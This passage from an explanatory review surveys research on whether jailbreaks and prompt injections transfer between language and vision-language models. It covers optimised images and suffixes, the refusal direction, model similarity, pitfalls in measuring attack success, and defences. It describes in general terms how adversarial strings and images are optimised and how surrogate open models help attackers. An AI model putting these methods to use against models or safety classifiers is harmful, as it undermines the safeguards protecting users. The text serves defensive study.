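Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that beat strong models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Selection could produce much the same pattern, since an attack has to be unusually strong to beat the hardest model. Contestants could also adapt an idea that had worked on one model to another, which would inflate transfer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found high transfer in an earlier contest and warns of correlated failures, where one attack works on many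 systems. That risk exists whichever explanation is right.

### Image jailbreaks of vision-language models

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so an attacker can optimise pixels, as with image classifiers. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models and found almost no transfer of jailbreak images between them, even though adversarial images transfer between classifiers and some text jailbreaks transfer between language models.

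The images always jailbroke the models they were optimised against, but they had almost no effect on other models, even ones with the same vision component or the same language model. Attacking several models at once is one of the oldest ways to improve transfer in image classification. Here, optimising an image against eight models took about as many steps as optimising it against one, but the image still failed on every model outside the group.

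The attack images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical parameters and one received extra training data, an image made on the first raised the second's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. The effect also faded with further training of the same model. Attacking eight very similar models together produced strong transfer to a ninth, but an outsider is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

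Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. They roughly estimate that a short text string has at most 10^100 possible values and an image about 10^2,000,000. The attacker can therefore find an image that works on eight models without exploiting anything a ninth shares.

Gupta and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on their distinction between changing an input and changing a model's hidden representation of it. Most of these vision-language models use a small connecting network to translate image features into a form the language model can use, and each connecting network learns its own translation. An altered image therefore acts on the language model like a change to its hidden activations, and there is no reason to expect that change to have the same effect in another model.

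They tested this with text strings optimised on pairs of vision-language models from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. The strings did transfer, though success rates on the other 14 models ranged from 0% to 100%. Transfer seemed stronger between models with the same underlying language model, while a shared vision component made little difference. Both explanations predict that text transfers better than images. But Gupta and colleagues also obtained transfer by optimising the image's representation after the connector, where the attacker still has enormous freedom, so too much freedom can't be the whole explanation.

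Their account covers models with a separate connector, and systems that process images and text together from the start may behave differently. The failed transfer attacks of 2024 also do not guarantee that closed models are safe. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that images optimised on one open model jailbroke three older commercial models 17% to 35% of the time on average.

### Refusal and shared representations

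Work on the causes of text transfer has concentrated on what happens inside the models. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used the refusal direction, a known pattern in a model's hidden activations. It is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones:

$$v = \bar{a}_{harmful} - \bar{a}_{harmless}$$

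Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it suppresses refusals of harmful ones. Ball and colleagues measured how far an added string pushes a request away from refusal:

$$\text{push} = a_{request} \cdot v - a_{request + string} \cdot v$$

Suppose the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a string moves a request's activations from (5, 1) to (2, 3). The push away from refusal is 5 − 2 = 3, and the remaining shift of 3 − 1 = 2 is at right angles to the refusal direction.

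Ball and colleagues generated 10,000 adversarial strings on each of four open models. Requests that only weakly activated the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing, were easier to jailbreak. The strings that worked on new requests were mainly those that pushed the activations far away from this direction. Shifts perpendicular to it mattered less, and their effect varied by model. How similar the new request was in meaning to the original explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success, so a developer who tests a string only on closely related requests could miss other requests on which it works.

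Strings made on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen 2.5, which was easier to jailbreak, than strings made on Qwen 2.5 did to Llama 3.2. The same asymmetry appeared in the prompt-injection contest.

The refusal direction does not explain why one string should push two separately trained models the same way. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, attribute this to similar internal representations. They gave 20 open models a fixed set of 10,329 jailbreak prompts and compared all 380 pairs. To measure similarity, they recorded which harmless prompts each model represents close together, linked each prompt to its nearest neighbours, and calculated the overlap between the two sets of links:

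$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

If two models have 100 links each and share 60, their overlap is 60/140, or about 0.43. Pairs with high overlap never showed weak transfer, but some pairs with low overlap also transferred well, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

This measure ignores rotations, because rotating a model's hidden space leaves every prompt's neighbours unchanged. Two models could therefore score a perfect 1 and still respond differently to the same change in their hidden activations, as in Gupta and colleagues' rotated networks. The two studies are compatible because a text jailbreak transfers only if the models organise inputs similarly, while an attack on hidden activations also requires them to use the same coordinates.

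Angell and colleagues found that prompts with a stronger effect on the source model were more likely to transfer. I-FGSM shows the opposite pattern with images. The difference is probably because most of their evidence comes from prompts that nobody had optimised on the source model. The strength of such a prompt reflects the prompt itself, whereas an optimised prompt's strength may come partly from overfitting to the source.

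The researchers also tested whether similarity causes transfer, by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Both similarity and transfer increased. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the researchers averaged over prompts that strongly jailbroke the imitating model, and training changed which prompts those were, so some of the increase could come from weaker prompts dropping out.

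### Same training, different weaknesses

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with the same data and safety training fail on the same prompts, as they would be expected to if shared training explained shared weaknesses. They used 150 models of one billion parameters each. For every prompt, they recorded how often each model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between models. They also checked how often the best of 91 jailbreak templates for one model was also the best for another.

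| What the two models have in common | Correlation | Best template unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety examples in a different order | 0.984 | 67% |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 27% |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 | Not reported |

Changing the random seed in pretraining changed the pattern of weaknesses much more than new data did. The pattern of failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts was enough to identify a model's pretraining run 98% of the time.

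A correlation of 0.779 is still high. The prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run on the same data only about 7% less often. Any two models have in common that some templates are strong against nearly everything and some requests are easy to refuse. They differ in which template works with which request. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) found a similar mixture of shared and individual weaknesses in five larger models, where any two shared 48% to 69% of their combined regions of failure. Crawford and colleagues' image classifiers also had both kinds.

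The data did account for about half the variation in how often models failed overall. Chang and colleagues used models that were very small by current standards, and they counted any coherent non-refusal as a failure, even if the answer was not useful. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for a frontier model by repeating whole pretraining runs.

### What an attack success rate measures

Many disagreements about transfer come from how it is measured. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates an underlying probability. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and both studies measure them accurately.

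The first condition easily fails when researchers allow different numbers of attempts. If a prompt works 5% of the time and a researcher counts it as successful when any of 50 independent answers succeeds, the success rate is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Another researcher who takes one answer per prompt will report 5% for the same prompt and model. Success rates for direct attacks, which are made on the victim model itself, also measure something different from success rates for transferred attacks.

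The judge's false positives matter most when transfer is rare. Suppose 2% of transferred prompts produce harmful answers, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. The measured rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 7%, more than three times the true rate. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judges counted answers as jailbreaks when the model had neither refused nor said anything harmful. Meade and colleagues subtracted the rate measured without the attack, which removes some of this error, but not the false positives that occur because an attack makes a model ramble.

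### What developers can test and change

A developer who tests a model with jailbreaks found on weak open models will probably underestimate the risk. The contest results suggest starting with attacks that have succeeded against the most robust models. Fenaux and colleagues' tests of defended image classifiers suggest the same approach.

Attack results for one checkpoint also may not hold for its successor. In tests by Chang and colleagues, repeating the safety training hardly changed which prompts worked, but a new pretraining run did. After a new pretraining run, developers should therefore search for new attacks as well as replay the old ones.

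Gupta and colleagues optimised changes to the hidden input of one Llama 3 model and found that they consistently worked on versions fine-tuned with other data, whereas such changes almost never worked between independently developed models. Companies that build on open models therefore have particular reason for caution, because an attacker who knows which open model a product is based on can get a very close surrogate for free. Fine-tuning alone is unlikely to remove the inherited weaknesses.

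Angell and colleagues doubt that safety training alone can solve the problem, because an attacker can imitate a model that refuses harmful requests by using only its harmless answers. They recommend separate classifiers to check a model's inputs and outputs. Developers can audit and update these classifiers without retraining the model. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise call for systems that detect jailbreak images, since their attacks succeeded against every model to which they had full access.

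A separate classifier is a neural network, so it may fail once an attacker knows its parameters, as the image denoisers did. If many companies relied on the same open classifier, attackers could optimise against it directly, and one successful attack might work against all of them. Attackers would find it harder to get a good surrogate for a classifier that is private and differs from those of other companies.

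Similarity between models can also help defenders. *Command-V* (2025) describes taking a small add-on that strengthens refusals in one Llama model and moving it to a larger one. Attack success on the larger model fell from 36.85% to 20.40%, compared with 28.55% after training that model directly. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) studied defences placed in the prompt, such as examples of refusals. Tuning them on a few representative models gave most of the benefit of tuning them for every model separately. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether defenders can use the transfer of jailbreaks from large models to small ones. If that transfer were reliable, a small model could answer first, using little compute, and a harmful answer would be a warning. A prompt that works only on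 the large model would get past this check, so its usefulness depends on how often jailbreaks fail to transfer.

For agents that can send email or change files, Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. These limits don't depend on predicting which attacks will transfer. For example, an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, even if an attack tricks it into trying.
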